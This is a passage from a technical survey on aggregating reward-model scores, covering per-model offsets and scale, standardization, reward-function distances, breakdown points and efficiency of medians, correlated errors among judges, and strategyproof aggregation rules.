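Two of the three models score B higher than A, but A has the higher median raw score, 5 compared with 1. A's median comes from the second model and B's from the first, so the comparison mostly reflects the difference between those models' offsets. Centering each model's pair of scores on zero removes the offsets and gives B the higher median. A has the higher mean with or without centering, because the third model scores A 19 points above B, while the other two each score B only one point above A.

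Treating the scores as vectors doesn't solve the problem. The geometric median of the three raw pairs is about (2.29, 1.05), so it also selects A. After centering, two of the three points coincide, so the geometric median is at that shared point and selects B.

With the correction that Eisenstein and colleagues add during training, reward models maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))\big]\;-\;\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-))^2\big],$$

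where $y^+$ is the preferred answer, $y^-$ is the rejected one and $\eta$ is a small positive number. (The paper prints a plus sign before $\eta$, but the term can only pull the sums towards zero if it is subtracted.) The first term depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the offset is free to minimize the second. For a prompt with a single comparison, the best offset makes the two scores sum to zero, exactly like the centering in the table. On new prompts, the network has to generalize where zero should be, so some offset may remain. Reward models trained on labels for individual answers, such as whether a summary is factual, don't need this correction.

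The other approach is to center the scores after training, by subtracting each model's average over the candidates. With two candidates and an odd number of models, the median then always follows the majority, but with three candidates it may not. If the three models in the example also score an answer C at −1, −11 and 1, each model's raw scores sum to zero, so centering changes nothing. The medians are 5 for A, 1 for B and −1 for C, so A wins again, although two of the three models still prefer B to A.

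Centering on a fixed reference answer keeps the other candidates from affecting the comparison, but the choice of reference can decide the result. A wins with a median of 8 to B's 2 when C is the reference, but B wins by 1 to 0 when A is the reference. Averaging over many reference answers would be less arbitrary than using any single one.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. For six open reward models on the HelpSteer2 dataset, the share was 34% to 64%, while for human ratings of the same answers it was about zero. This is strong evidence that the scores contain large prompt-level offsets unrelated to the quality of the answers. It doesn't show how much those offsets differ between models, which matters because an offset that all the models share would not harm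 the median.

Removing prompt averages also discards useful information if developers want to compare answers to different prompts, for instance to select training data. On an earlier dataset, HelpSteer, the human ratings did vary between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used each of the six models to select the top 30% of answers across all prompts, with and without centering. Centering left every ranking within a prompt unchanged but lowered the average helpfulness of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The prompt averages are irrelevant for best-of-*n*, since all the candidates answer the same prompt.

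### Scale

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that reward models also differ strikingly in the scale and range of their scores. In principle, Bradley–Terry training fixes the scale, because each difference between two responses' scores corresponds to a definite probability that one is preferred. But a model that can rank all its training comparisons correctly can always lower its training loss by stretching its scores further, so the scale also depends on how long training lasts and how noisy the data are.

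Suppose two models score A one point higher than B, and a third scores B one point higher than A. If the third model's scores are multiplied by 10, the mean lead for A falls from 0.33 to −2.67 and the midrange falls from 0 to −4.5, but the median lead stays at 1. Rescaling a model's scores can't change which of two answers it scores higher, so it can't change the median's choice when there are only two answers, though it can when there are more.

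The usual remedy is to standardize each model's scores by subtracting their average over the candidates and dividing by their standard deviation. With two candidates, this turns every model's scores into −1 and 1, so the mean becomes a majority vote. In the example from the offset problem, standardizing changes the mean's choice from A to B. It also limits how far one broken model can move the mean, which is one of the main reasons for using a median.

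Standardizing also causes problems. If a model scores four answers 0, 1, 2 and 100, the standardized scores are about −0.60, −0.58, −0.55 and 1.73. The extreme score has shrunk, but the other three are now so close together that the model has almost no effect on how those answers compare. If a model gives all the answers nearly the same score, dividing by the tiny standard deviation magnifies its noise.

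*GDPO* (2026) standardizes each reward separately within the group of answers to a prompt, then adds them up. GRPO, an older and widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, adds the rewards first and standardizes the sum. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026), Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues compared the two when training a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools. With three rewards, for accuracy, format and length, GDPO had a held-out accuracy of 0.446 against 0.397 for GRPO, but GRPO's results varied widely between runs. With two or four rewards, GRPO did about as well or slightly better. On this evidence, standardizing each reward first isn't clearly worthwhile.

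Standardizing also changes the reward's weight relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty's strength $\lambda$. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that adding a constant for each prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged, while rescaling by prompt changes the reward's weight against the penalty. Developers who switch rules or standardize therefore need to tune $\lambda$ again, or they may mistake a change in optimization strength for an effect of the rule.

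### Distances between reward functions

Offsets and scale also matter when measuring the distance between two whole reward functions. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that the ordinary distance can be large when two functions rank policies the same way and small when they don't. Multiplying a reward function by 1,000 moves it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. Multiplying it by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two functions that are close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

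*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed a distance called EPIC that avoids this. EPIC first removes potential shaping, a kind of reward that can't affect which policy is optimal. For a chatbot that gives one answer and stops, potential shaping is an offset for each prompt. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted functions and takes $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$ as the distance. The distance is 0 for functions that differ only in offsets and positive scale, and 1 for exact opposites.

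A small EPIC distance limits how much reward is lost by optimizing one function instead of the other, if the distance is measured on data that cover what the optimized policies do. Skalse and colleagues later showed that this guarantee applies only to optimal policies, and that EPIC gives no bound under their definition of worst-case loss. Their STARC distances also remove irrelevant differences and then normalize, but they bound the worst-case loss from above and below. Unlike EPIC, they depend on how the environment responds to actions.

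Both distances were designed to compare reward functions, but they also suggest a way to combine the functions. One can center each model's scores for every prompt, divide them by the model's overall spread and take the geometric median. The distance between two models is then twice their EPIC distance, so a model loses weight for ranking answers unusually rather than for using large numbers. A model whose scores are wrong only on rare garbled answers can still keep most of its weight. Gleave and colleagues suggest using distances to cluster reward models trained by different methods and trusting the larger clusters more. That is reasonable if the models' mistakes are independent, but models that share a mistake, such as overrating long answers, would also form a cluster.

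### Transforming rewards before adding them

Centering and standardizing only shift and stretch a model's scores. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, bend them as well. They call an answer good if it would beat a reference answer with score $r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)$, and combine the rewards for several qualities as

$$u(x,y)=\sum_i \log\sigma\big(r_i(x,y)-r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

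Each term is the log of the probability that the answer is good on one quality. If the judgments of different qualities are independent given the prompt and the answer, the sum is the log of the probability that the answer is good on all of them.

For example, suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while a second answer has a 45% chance on one and 99% on the other. Their raw rewards have the same sum, about 4.39. But the first answer has an 81% chance of being good on both and the second only 45%, so the transformed reward raises the first answer's probability relative to the second's by a factor of about 1.8 (with $\lambda=1$). The transformation also weakens the incentive to pursue very high scores. Going from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of beating the reference makes an answer 10 times as likely under the raw reward, but only 1.01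 times as likely under the transformed one.

Wang and colleagues trained one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, then optimized a language model against both. They counted an answer as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both qualities. Optimizing the sum of transformed rewards produced more wins than optimizing the best weighted sum of raw rewards, both in best-of-*n* and in reinforcement learning. The larger model was trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the smaller models' errors. In a separate test on helpfulness, a judge not trained on those data also favored the transformation.

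Centering the scores and applying a nonlinear transform helped only when done together. Centering alone changed nothing, as expected, because it only adds a constant to all the scores for a prompt. Applying the transform without centering gave worse results than using the raw reward, because each prompt's scores have an arbitrary offset, so a fixed threshold means something different for every prompt.

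This method suits qualities that an answer should have all at once, but is less suitable for several noisy estimates of the same quality. Well above the reference, extra points add almost nothing to the transformed score, but well below it each lost point lowers that score by nearly a full point. A faulty model can therefore raise an answer's total only slightly by overrating it, but can lower it a lot by underrating it. In the centered example from the offset problem, the transformed sums are about −1.9 for A and −10.4 for B, so A wins even though only the third model scores it higher. With an odd number of already centered models, applying the same curve to all of them doesn't change which answer has the highest median, because the curve preserves order.

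### Correlated scores

If two scores measure nearly the same quality, that quality can be counted twice. Like a change of units, this affects the geometric median but not the coordinate-wise median. For example, take the first three ratings of the running example, (0,2), (2,0) and (2,4). Recording harmlessness twice has the same effect on distances as stretching its axis by a factor of 1.41, and the geometric median's helpfulness score falls from 0.85 to 0.37. Axes can also be stretched deliberately, as in the skewed geometric median, which is discussed two sections below.

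A sum of rewards for different qualities has a similar problem. *GEOMA* (Gupta, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) addresses it by rescaling the reward vectors with their covariance, so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then combines them with a rule that favors balanced results, such as Nash welfare (based on the product of the rewards) or a smooth minimum. Despite the "geometric" in its full name, GEOMA doesn't use the geometric median. Gupta and colleagues report that it improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning by 1.5% on average over GDPO and used tokens 1.5 times as efficiently. GEOMA changes both the scaling and the combining rule, so these gains can't be credited to the covariance step alone.

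Olaleye and colleagues tested covariance rescaling with an ordinary weighted sum and found that it can give the less important reward a negative weight. With two rewards weighted $a>b>0$, this happens whenever their correlation exceeds $2ab/(a^2+b^2)$. For weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the effective weights become 2.94 and −2.01, so the policy can raise its combined score by doing worse on the second reward. When they trained a model on math problems with rewards for accuracy and format, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising.

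In the tool-calling experiments, the rescaled method achieved a higher training reward than GDPO with three or four rewards, but its held-out accuracy was no better with three and about 0.03 lower with four. It also normalized the rewards differently from GDPO, so the rescaling may not have caused either result. Two equally weighted rewards never reverse, so the risk of reversal is smaller for ensembles that weight their members equally. For near-duplicates with unequal weights, Olaleye and colleagues recommend merging the rewards or leaving them unrescaled.

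## How many faulty reward models can each rule withstand?

Even when reward models give comparable scores, some of them may be faulty. A training run can fail without anyone noticing, or the software that reads a score can misplace a decimal point. Statisticians summarize a rule's tolerance for such faults as its breakdown point, the smallest share of inputs that must go wrong before the output can move arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather, in *The Breakdown Point*, trace the idea to Hampel in 1968, and the version for finite samples to Donoho and Huber in the early 1980s. Lopuhaa and Rousseeuw (1991), in *Breakdown Points of Affine Equivariant Estimators of Multivariate Location and Covariance Matrices*, write it as

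$$\varepsilon^*=\min_{1\le m\le N}\Big\{\frac{m}{N}\;:\;\sup_{Y_m}\lVert T(X)-T(Y_m)\rVert=\infty\Big\},$$

where $T$ is the rule, $X$ is the original set of $N$ ratings and $Y_m$ is any set that replaces $m$ of them with something else.

In the running example, a fifth rating of (100, 2) moves the mean to (21.2, 2) and the minimax center to (50, 2), while both medians stay at (2, 2).

### One fault breaks the mean and the minimax center

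If one of $N$ ratings moves by a distance $D$, their mean moves by $D/N$. A larger ensemble makes this shift smaller, but $D$ has no limit, so a single bad rating can still move the mean anywhere.

The minimax center has the same breakdown point, $1/N$, but it is far more fragile. In one dimension, raising the highest score by $D$ raises the midrange by $D/2$, however many models there are. Something similar holds with several qualities. Suppose the good ratings all lie within a distance $r$ of some point, and the faulty one is a distance $D$ from it. A ball of diameter $D+r$ can hold them all, so the smallest enclosing ball has a radius of at most $(D+r)/2$. Its center can't be farther than that from the faulty rating, so it must be at least

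$$D-\frac{D+r}{2}=\frac{D-r}{2}$$

from the point that the good ratings surround. With the fifth rating at (100,2), the good ratings lie within 2 of (2,2) and $D$ is 98. The formula gives 48, which is exactly how far the minimax center moves.

The number of models doesn't appear in this formula. In an ensemble of 100, one distant outlier moves the minimax center about 50 times as far as it moves the mean.

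### Both medians hold until half the models are faulty

The coordinate-wise median of five models' ratings is the third-highest score on each quality. If two models are faulty, at most two scores can lie above the highest good score and at most two below the lowest, so the median stays within the range of the good scores. Three faulty models can push the median outside that range. If all three give a score of a million, for example, the median is a million. With an even number of models, half are enough to do this, because the median is the midpoint of the two middle scores and one of those can be faulty.

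The geometric median can withstand any minority of faulty ratings. Far away from the good ratings, their unit pulls all point in nearly the same direction and add up to almost $N-m$. The $m$ faulty ratings can pull the other way with a force of at most $m$, so the geometric median can't be far away while they are a minority. Once they make up half, they can all be at one distant point and hold the geometric median there, because the good ratings' total pull can't exceed $m$. El-Mhamdi and colleagues draw the same contrast for people who collude, where a single participant can steer the average anywhere but no minority can do that to the geometric median.

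Both medians therefore break when the number of faults reaches $N/2$, rounded up. Lopuhaa and Rousseeuw proved that no rule can do better if its output shifts along with its inputs. To see why when $N$ is even, consider shifting half of the ratings by the same huge amount. The resulting set is half corrupted relative to both the original set and a copy in which every rating has shifted by that amount. A rule that withstood this much corruption would have to give an output close to its outputs for both the original and the copy, but those two outputs are a huge distance apart.

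A rule that always returns (2,2) escapes this limit. It never breaks down, and it is useless.

### How far can a minority push a median?

Faulty models still have some influence below the breakdown point. If two good models score an answer 1 and 5, a faulty third score can put the median anywhere between them. In the running example, changing the fifth rating to (−100, 2) moves the geometric median from (2, 2) to about (0.85, 2) but doesn't move the coordinate-wise median.

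Stanislav Minsker proved a limit on this influence in *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces*. Suppose a share of at least $1-a$ of the ratings lies within a distance $r$ of the truth, with $a$ below one half. Then the geometric median lies within

$$\frac{1-a}{\sqrt{1-2a}}\;r$$

of the truth, wherever the other ratings are.

| Share of faulty ratings, $a$ | For example | Largest possible error |
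|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | one in five | 1.03 $r$ |
| 1/3 | one in three | 1.15 $r$ |
| 0.4 | two in five | 1.34 $r$ |
| 0.45 | nine in twenty | 1.74 $r$ |

The proof uses the pulls again. Suppose the geometric median is a distance $\Delta > r$ from the truth. From there, the ball containing the good ratings fills a cone whose half-angle $\gamma$ satisfies $\sin\gamma=r/\Delta$. Every good rating lies in the cone, so each pulls towards the truth with a force of at least $\cos\gamma$. The faulty ratings can pull the other way with a combined force of at most $aN$. The forces balance at the geometric median, so $(1-a)\cos\gamma\le a$. Replacing $\cos\gamma$ with $\sqrt{1-r^2/\Delta^2}$ and solving for $\Delta$ gives the bound.

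With three models, the error can reach the bound. This happens, for example, when the truth is at the origin, the good ratings are at $(0.87r, 0.5r)$ and $(0.87r, -0.5r)$, and the faulty one is far to the right on the horizontal axis. The three pulls then balance at $(1.15r, 0)$. The good ratings are usually more spread out around the truth than this, so the error is smaller. In the running example, the lemma bounds the geometric median's distance from (2,2) by 2.07, but the rating at (−100,2) moves it only 1.15.

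The coordinate-wise median's error can't exceed $r$ when each answer has a single score, but errors on separate qualities can combine into a larger one. Suppose the truth is $(0,0)$, three good ratings are at $(r,0)$, $(0,r)$ and $(0,0)$, and two faulty models give enormous scores on both qualities. The coordinate-wise median is then $(r,r)$, which is $1.41r$ from the truth. With three qualities, two faulty models among five can produce an error of $1.73r$, while the geometric median's error is at most $1.34r$ for any number of qualities.

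### Three models tolerate one fault, and so do four

The median of three models has a breakdown point of 2/3, meaning that two faults are enough to break it. Three models therefore tolerate only one fault, as Acharya and colleagues point out, even though 2/3 is more than one half. Five models tolerate two faults and seven tolerate three. Adding one model to an odd number of models does not increase the tolerance.

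It can even make things worse. Suppose each model fails on 10% of answers, independently of the others. The chance that at least half of them fail on the same answer is:

| Number of models | Faults tolerated | Chance that at least half fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 3 | 1 | 2.8% |
| 4 | 1 | 5.2% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.9% |
| 9 | 4 | 0.09% |

A fourth model is one more that can fail, and two failures are still enough to corrupt the median. They don't always do so, since the median stays between the two good scores when the wrong scores fall on opposite sides of them. Still, the table is a good reason to prefer an odd number of models.

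Minsker proved a general version of the pattern in the table. If the estimates are independent and each is usually close to the truth, the chance of a large error in their geometric median falls exponentially with the number of estimates. These results depend on independence, which is the assumption least likely to hold for language models.

### What the breakdown point leaves out

The definition assumes that outputs can be infinitely far apart, a condition that *Breakdown and Groups* states explicitly. But many judges score on a fixed scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, for example, no output can be more than 10 points off, so no rule breaks down, and the size of the error matters instead.

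The ranking of the rules can then reverse. Changing one of five scores on this scale moves the mean by at most 2 points and the midrange by at most 5. It can move the median by all 10, because if the other four scores are 0, 0, 10 and 10, the median equals the fifth score. The median protects against a faulty model when the good models roughly agree, but if they split into two equal camps, the faulty model can place the median anywhere between them.

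Bias is the other omission. Suppose a fifth of a very large ensemble scores an answer exactly $D$ too high, while the good models' errors follow a Gaussian distribution centered on zero with standard deviation $\sigma$. The mean is then too high by $0.2D$. If $D$ is above about $0.32\sigma$, the faulty scores all lie above the median, so the half of the ensemble below it consists of good models. That half is 62.5% of the good models, which puts the median about $0.32\sigma$ too high, however large $D$ is. The mean's bias is about six times the median's when $D = 10\sigma$, but it is smaller than the median's when $D$ is below about $1.6\sigma$.

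So a median protects well against gross errors, but not against a minority of models that overrate an answer slightly. Making the ensemble larger doesn't help, because both biases depend on the share of faulty models, not their number.

### What a median costs when nothing is wrong

If every model is sound and their errors are independent and Gaussian, the mean is the most precise of the four rules. A median ignores how far away the other scores are. Its efficiency is the mean's variance divided by the median's, so an efficiency of 0.64 means that the median of 100 models is about as precise as the mean of 64.

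For the ordinary median of many scores, the efficiency is $2/\pi$, or 0.64. The coordinate-wise median has this efficiency for any number of qualities, because it treats each one separately. The geometric median does better as the number of qualities $d$ grows. If the errors on different qualities are independent and equally large, its efficiency in a large ensemble is

$$\frac{2}{d}\left(\frac{\Gamma\big(\tfrac{d+1}{2}\big)}{\Gamma\big(\tfrac{d}{2}\big)}\right)^{2},$$

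where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

| Number of qualities | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.95 |

The geometric median weights each rating by one over its distance from that median. When each rating has many independent errors, some are large and others small, so the total distances are nearly equal. The weights are then nearly equal too, and the geometric median is close to the mean. If helpfulness and harmlessness scores rise and fall together, the ratings effectively vary in fewer dimensions, and much of this advantage disappears.

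Small ensembles give a surprising result for the midrange. These are the efficiencies for a single score per answer:

| Number of models | Median | Midrange |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

With three or five clean Gaussian scores, the midrange is more precise than the median. The median of five such scores is only about as precise as a mean of 3.5 scores. As the ensemble grows, the midrange's efficiency falls towards zero because it uses only two of the scores.

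### When heavy tails reverse the ranking

The mean easily loses its advantage when errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are more common than under a Gaussian. If one error in ten comes from a Gaussian with three times the usual standard deviation, the median is already as precise as the mean in a large ensemble. If one error in twenty comes from a Gaussian with ten times the usual standard deviation, the mean needs about three and a half times as many models to match the median. In the extreme case of Cauchy errors, the mean of a thousand scores is no more precise than a single score, while the median still becomes more precise as models are added.

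If one error in ten or twenty is large, the pattern is hard to spot in an ensemble of five, and a developer who checks a few dozen ordinary answers might well conclude that the errors are Gaussian. Optimization also favors answers that some model badly overrates, so large errors matter more than their frequency suggests. When a developer knows little about how the models fail, it therefore seems reasonable to accept the median's lower accuracy under Gaussian errors in exchange for protection against large ones.

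Heavy tails also led Minsker to use the geometric median. His method splits a data set into groups, averages each group and takes the geometric median of the averages. He compared its error bound with one for the coordinate-wise median of the same averages. At 90% confidence, the geometric median has the better bound only in 165 or more dimensions, and at 99% confidence only in 15,806 or more. These upper bounds may not reflect the actual errors, but they give no reason to prefer the geometric median for only a few qualities.

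### Correlated errors and the effective number of models

So far the good models have erred independently. Suppose instead that each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and that the errors of any two models have correlation $c$. The variance of the mean's error combines $N$ variances and $N(N-1)$ covariances:

$$\frac{N\sigma^2+N(N-1)\,c\,\sigma^2}{N^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{N_{\text{eff}}},\qquad N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)c}.$$

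The ensemble's mean is as precise as the mean of $N_{\text{eff}}$ independent models. With a correlation of $c = 0.2$, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 2.8 for five models and 3.6 for ten. It can't exceed $1/c$, which is 5 here, however many models the ensemble has.

Switching to a median doesn't raise this ceiling. Each model's error can be treated as the sum of a part that all the models share and a part of its own. The shared part shifts every model's score by the same amount, so all four rules pass it on in full. Correlation does shrink the median's disadvantage relative to the mean, because the rules differ only in how well they reduce the separate errors. For nine models with Gaussian errors and a correlation of 0.39, the mean is as accurate as an average of 2.18 independent models, and the median is as accurate as an average of 2.03.

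Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, connect this formula to best-of-*n*. If the errors have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the mean overrates the selected answer by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n/N_{\text{eff}}}$ on average, apart from any offset common to all the answers. With 32 candidates, that limit is $1.3\sigma$ for four independent models. In their test, four scoring models had an effective number of only about 1.5, which raises the limit to $2.1\sigma$. However, they measured errors against another model's scores, and they prove that noise in those scores cannot be distinguished from an error shared by the whole ensemble, so the true effective number could be higher.

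### How correlated are language models' errors?

Most measurements concern language models prompted to act as judges, rather than trained reward models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority label. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would have been expected if their errors were independent.

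The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% predicted for independent judges. Two standard methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of that gap, even when Kohli gave them the correct answers. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, where a "wrong" answer may be a defensible minority view. But a test on ordinary preference comparisons also gave an effective number of 2.0.

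Newer and better judges don't seem to be more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on 400 pairs of answers:

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
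| Frontier and open models together | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three judges from different companies made few errors, but they made them on the same items. Adding weak open models to the six frontier models doubled the effective number and improved the vote slightly. The three strong judges alone still did better, so a high effective number does not make up for less accurate models.

Other tasks show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among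 human forecasters in earlier research. Forecasting errors are especially prone to correlation, because an event that surprises everyone gives every forecaster an error in the same direction.

Researchers disagree about what causes the correlation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that it was higher between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or architecture. Hossain and colleagues found that sharing a developer made almost no difference among their six frontier judges, with a correlation of 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Six models are too few to settle the question, but choosing judges from different companies doesn't guarantee independence.

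### Copies of a reward model

An average correlation can hide a small group of models that are near copies of one another. This is a plausible problem for reward models, because developers build many of them from a few base models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about freedom and success, and those built on Gemma to words about love and friendship. The difference also appeared when the researchers trained reward models from both bases on the same preference data. They tested mainly one-word answers, and the differences were moderate, so reward models with the same base are not copies, but they do share leanings that preference training fails to remove.

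To see what copies do, take the second and third ratings of the running example, (2,0) and (2,4), and a third model that rates the answer (10,2). Then add two exact copies of that model:

| Rule | One model at (10,2) | Three copies at (10,2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (4.67, 2) | (6.8, 2) |
| Geometric median | (3.15, 2) | (10, 2) |
| Coordinate-wise median | (2, 2) | (10, 2) |
| Minimax center | (5.75, 2) | (5.75, 2) |

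The copies form a majority of the five models, so both medians equal the copied rating. Near-copies have almost the same effect. If three of five ratings lie within a small distance $r$ of one point, then by Minsker's lemma the geometric median lies within $1.34r$ of that point, even if the point is far from the truth. Exact copies don't move the minimax center, because repeating a rating leaves the largest distance unchanged.

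The effective-number formula overstates the precision of the medians here. Suppose the three distinct models have independent Gaussian errors on a single score. Three of the ten pairs are copies with a correlation of 1 and the other seven have a correlation of 0, so the average correlation is 0.3 and the formula gives 2.27 effective models. That is correct for the mean, but the median always equals the copied model's score, so it is only as precise as one model. The midrange is more precise than the mean, equivalent to 2.76 models, because it in effect uses each distinct model once. However, a single extreme score can still make the midrange badly wrong.

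Hossain and colleagues found that concentrating errors in a subgroup of judges could lower the average correlation while making majority decisions less reliable. Developers should therefore look at the correlations between individual pairs of models, not just the average.

In social choice theory, a voting rule is independent of clones if adding a near-duplicate candidate doesn't change the result. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, apply this idea to RLHF, but their clones are near-duplicate answers in the comparison data, not copied reward models. They show that the standard way of fitting a reward model can violate this property. With a penalty on large scores, it ranks answers by their average win rate against the others, which depends on which other answers are in the data.

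Suppose 65% of annotators rank three answers B, A, C and the other 35% rank them A, C, B. Answer A wins 35% of its comparisons with B and all of those with C, an average of 67.5%. B wins 65% of its comparisons with each of the others, so A ranks first by average win rate. If we add a clone of B that beats B half the time, A's average falls to 56.7% and B's to 60%, so B overtakes A although nobody's opinion has changed. Procaccia and colleagues fix this by giving less weight to answers that resemble many others, and they prove that near-duplicates then have little effect on the fitted rewards.

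By the same reasoning, copied reward models could share one vote, for example by averaging all the models built on the same base before combining the groups. This would restore the left-hand column of the table above. Gleave and colleagues suggest the opposite, which is to trust larger clusters of similar models more.

Scores alone can't show whether models agree because they are right or because they share a mistake. If every model overrates an answer by three points, the scores are the same as if the models were accurate and the answer were three points better. Afrin and Shihab prove this and conclude that detecting a shared error requires outside evidence or further assumptions. Hossain and colleagues used 100 examples with trusted labels to choose between a majority vote and rules designed for correlated judges. Their method chose the majority vote on each of eight data sets of factual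 claims.

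## Can someone who supplies a reward model gain by misreporting it?

The people who supply a reward model may distort the combined result on purpose, as well as by accident when the model is faulty. Suppose five communities each send in scores for the same answer. Each has a target, the vector of scores it would give honestly, and sends a report, which may differ from the target. Assume each community wants the combined vector to be as close as possible to its target in straight-line distance, leaving aside for now that it may care more about the policy trained on the combined scores. A rule for combining the reports is strategyproof if no community can bring the result closer to its target by misreporting, whatever the others report.

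Economists call this the facility location problem, in which residents say where they want a library and a rule picks the site. *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in $\mathbb{R}^d$* (2025) describes it as the canonical problem in mechanism design without money, the study of rules for self-interested people who can't pay each other.

### Two rules that one person can steer

Under the mean, one person can get exactly what they want. If there are $N$ people and the others report $a_i$, a person with target $t$ reports

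$$s=Nt-\sum_{\text{others}}a_i.$$

All the reports then add up to $Nt$, so their mean is $t$.

The person can move the minimax center to $t$ just as easily. They find the other report farthest from $t$ and submit its reflection through $t$. The ball centered at $t$ with these two points on its surface contains all the other reports, since none is farther from $t$. The two points are the ends of a diameter, so no smaller ball can contain both, and $t$ is therefore the minimax center.

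In the running example, let the fifth person have the target (3,2):

| Rule | Result of an honest report | Best false report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1.8, 2) | (9, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Minimax center | (2, 2) | (6, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Coordinate-wise median | (2, 2) | none helps | (2, 2) |
| Geometric median | (2, 2) | none helps | (2, 2) |

The coordinate-wise median stays at (2,2) whatever the fifth person reports. The other four helpfulness scores are 0, 2, 2 and 2, and the other four harmlessness scores are 0, 2, 2 and 4, so the middle score is 2 on both qualities. Under the geometric median, the fifth person can pull the result with a force of at most one unit. The other four pull left with a combined force of 2.89 at (3,2), and with more than one unit at every point to the right of (2,2), so the fifth person can't move the result there.

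A person must know the others' scores to move the mean exactly to their target, but they can gain with only a rough idea of those scores. Here any helpfulness report between 3 and 15 beats the honest one. If several people misreport, their reports can become more and more extreme. For example, suppose two people have targets 0 and 1. The first reports −1 to bring the mean to 0, the second reports 3 to bring it to 1, the first goes to −3, the second to 5, and so on until they reach the ends of the scale.

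### Why exaggeration doesn't move a median

Suppose an odd number of people each report one score and the rule returns the median. If someone's target is above the median, reporting any other score above the median gives the same result as reporting the target. Reporting a score below the median can only move it down, away from the target. Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, call such rules "uncompromising", because people can't pull the result toward their targets by taking extreme positions.

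The argument works without distances whenever preferences are single-peaked, meaning that people like a result less the further it moves from their target in either direction. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, characterized every rule for this setting that is strategyproof, efficient and treats everyone alike. Each rule adds $N-1$ fixed scores, now called phantom voters, to the $N$ real ones and takes the median of all the scores. With half the phantoms at each extreme, the result is the ordinary median. With all of them at the bottom, it is the lowest real score, so taking the minimum is also strategyproof for single-peaked preferences.

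With an even number of people, the usual convention of taking the midpoint of the two middle scores lets someone gain by misreporting. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of two people with targets 0 and 1. The first can report −1 and move the midpoint from 0.5 to 0. Always taking the lower of the two middle scores prevents this, as does adding one phantom.

The one-dimensional median is even group strategyproof, meaning that no coalition, including a majority, can misreport in a way that makes all its members better off. If the members' targets are all on one side of the median, they can't move it closer to those targets, and if the targets are on both sides, any move makes at least one member worse off.

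### Several qualities at once

The coordinate-wise median is strategyproof when preferences are separable, meaning that what a person wants on one quality doesn't depend on the result for another. A false report either leaves the median of each quality where it is or moves it further from the value that person wants. This holds however the person weights the qualities, so someone who cares ten times as much about harmlessness as about helpfulness still has no reason to lie.

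Border and Jordan proved that if preferences are separable and a strategyproof rule returns the common target whenever everyone has the same one, the rule must consist of a separate strategyproof rule for each coordinate. Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti described this family of rules in another way, by listing which coalitions can keep the result at or above a given level. For the median, any majority can do this. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, connect this description to Moulin's phantoms.

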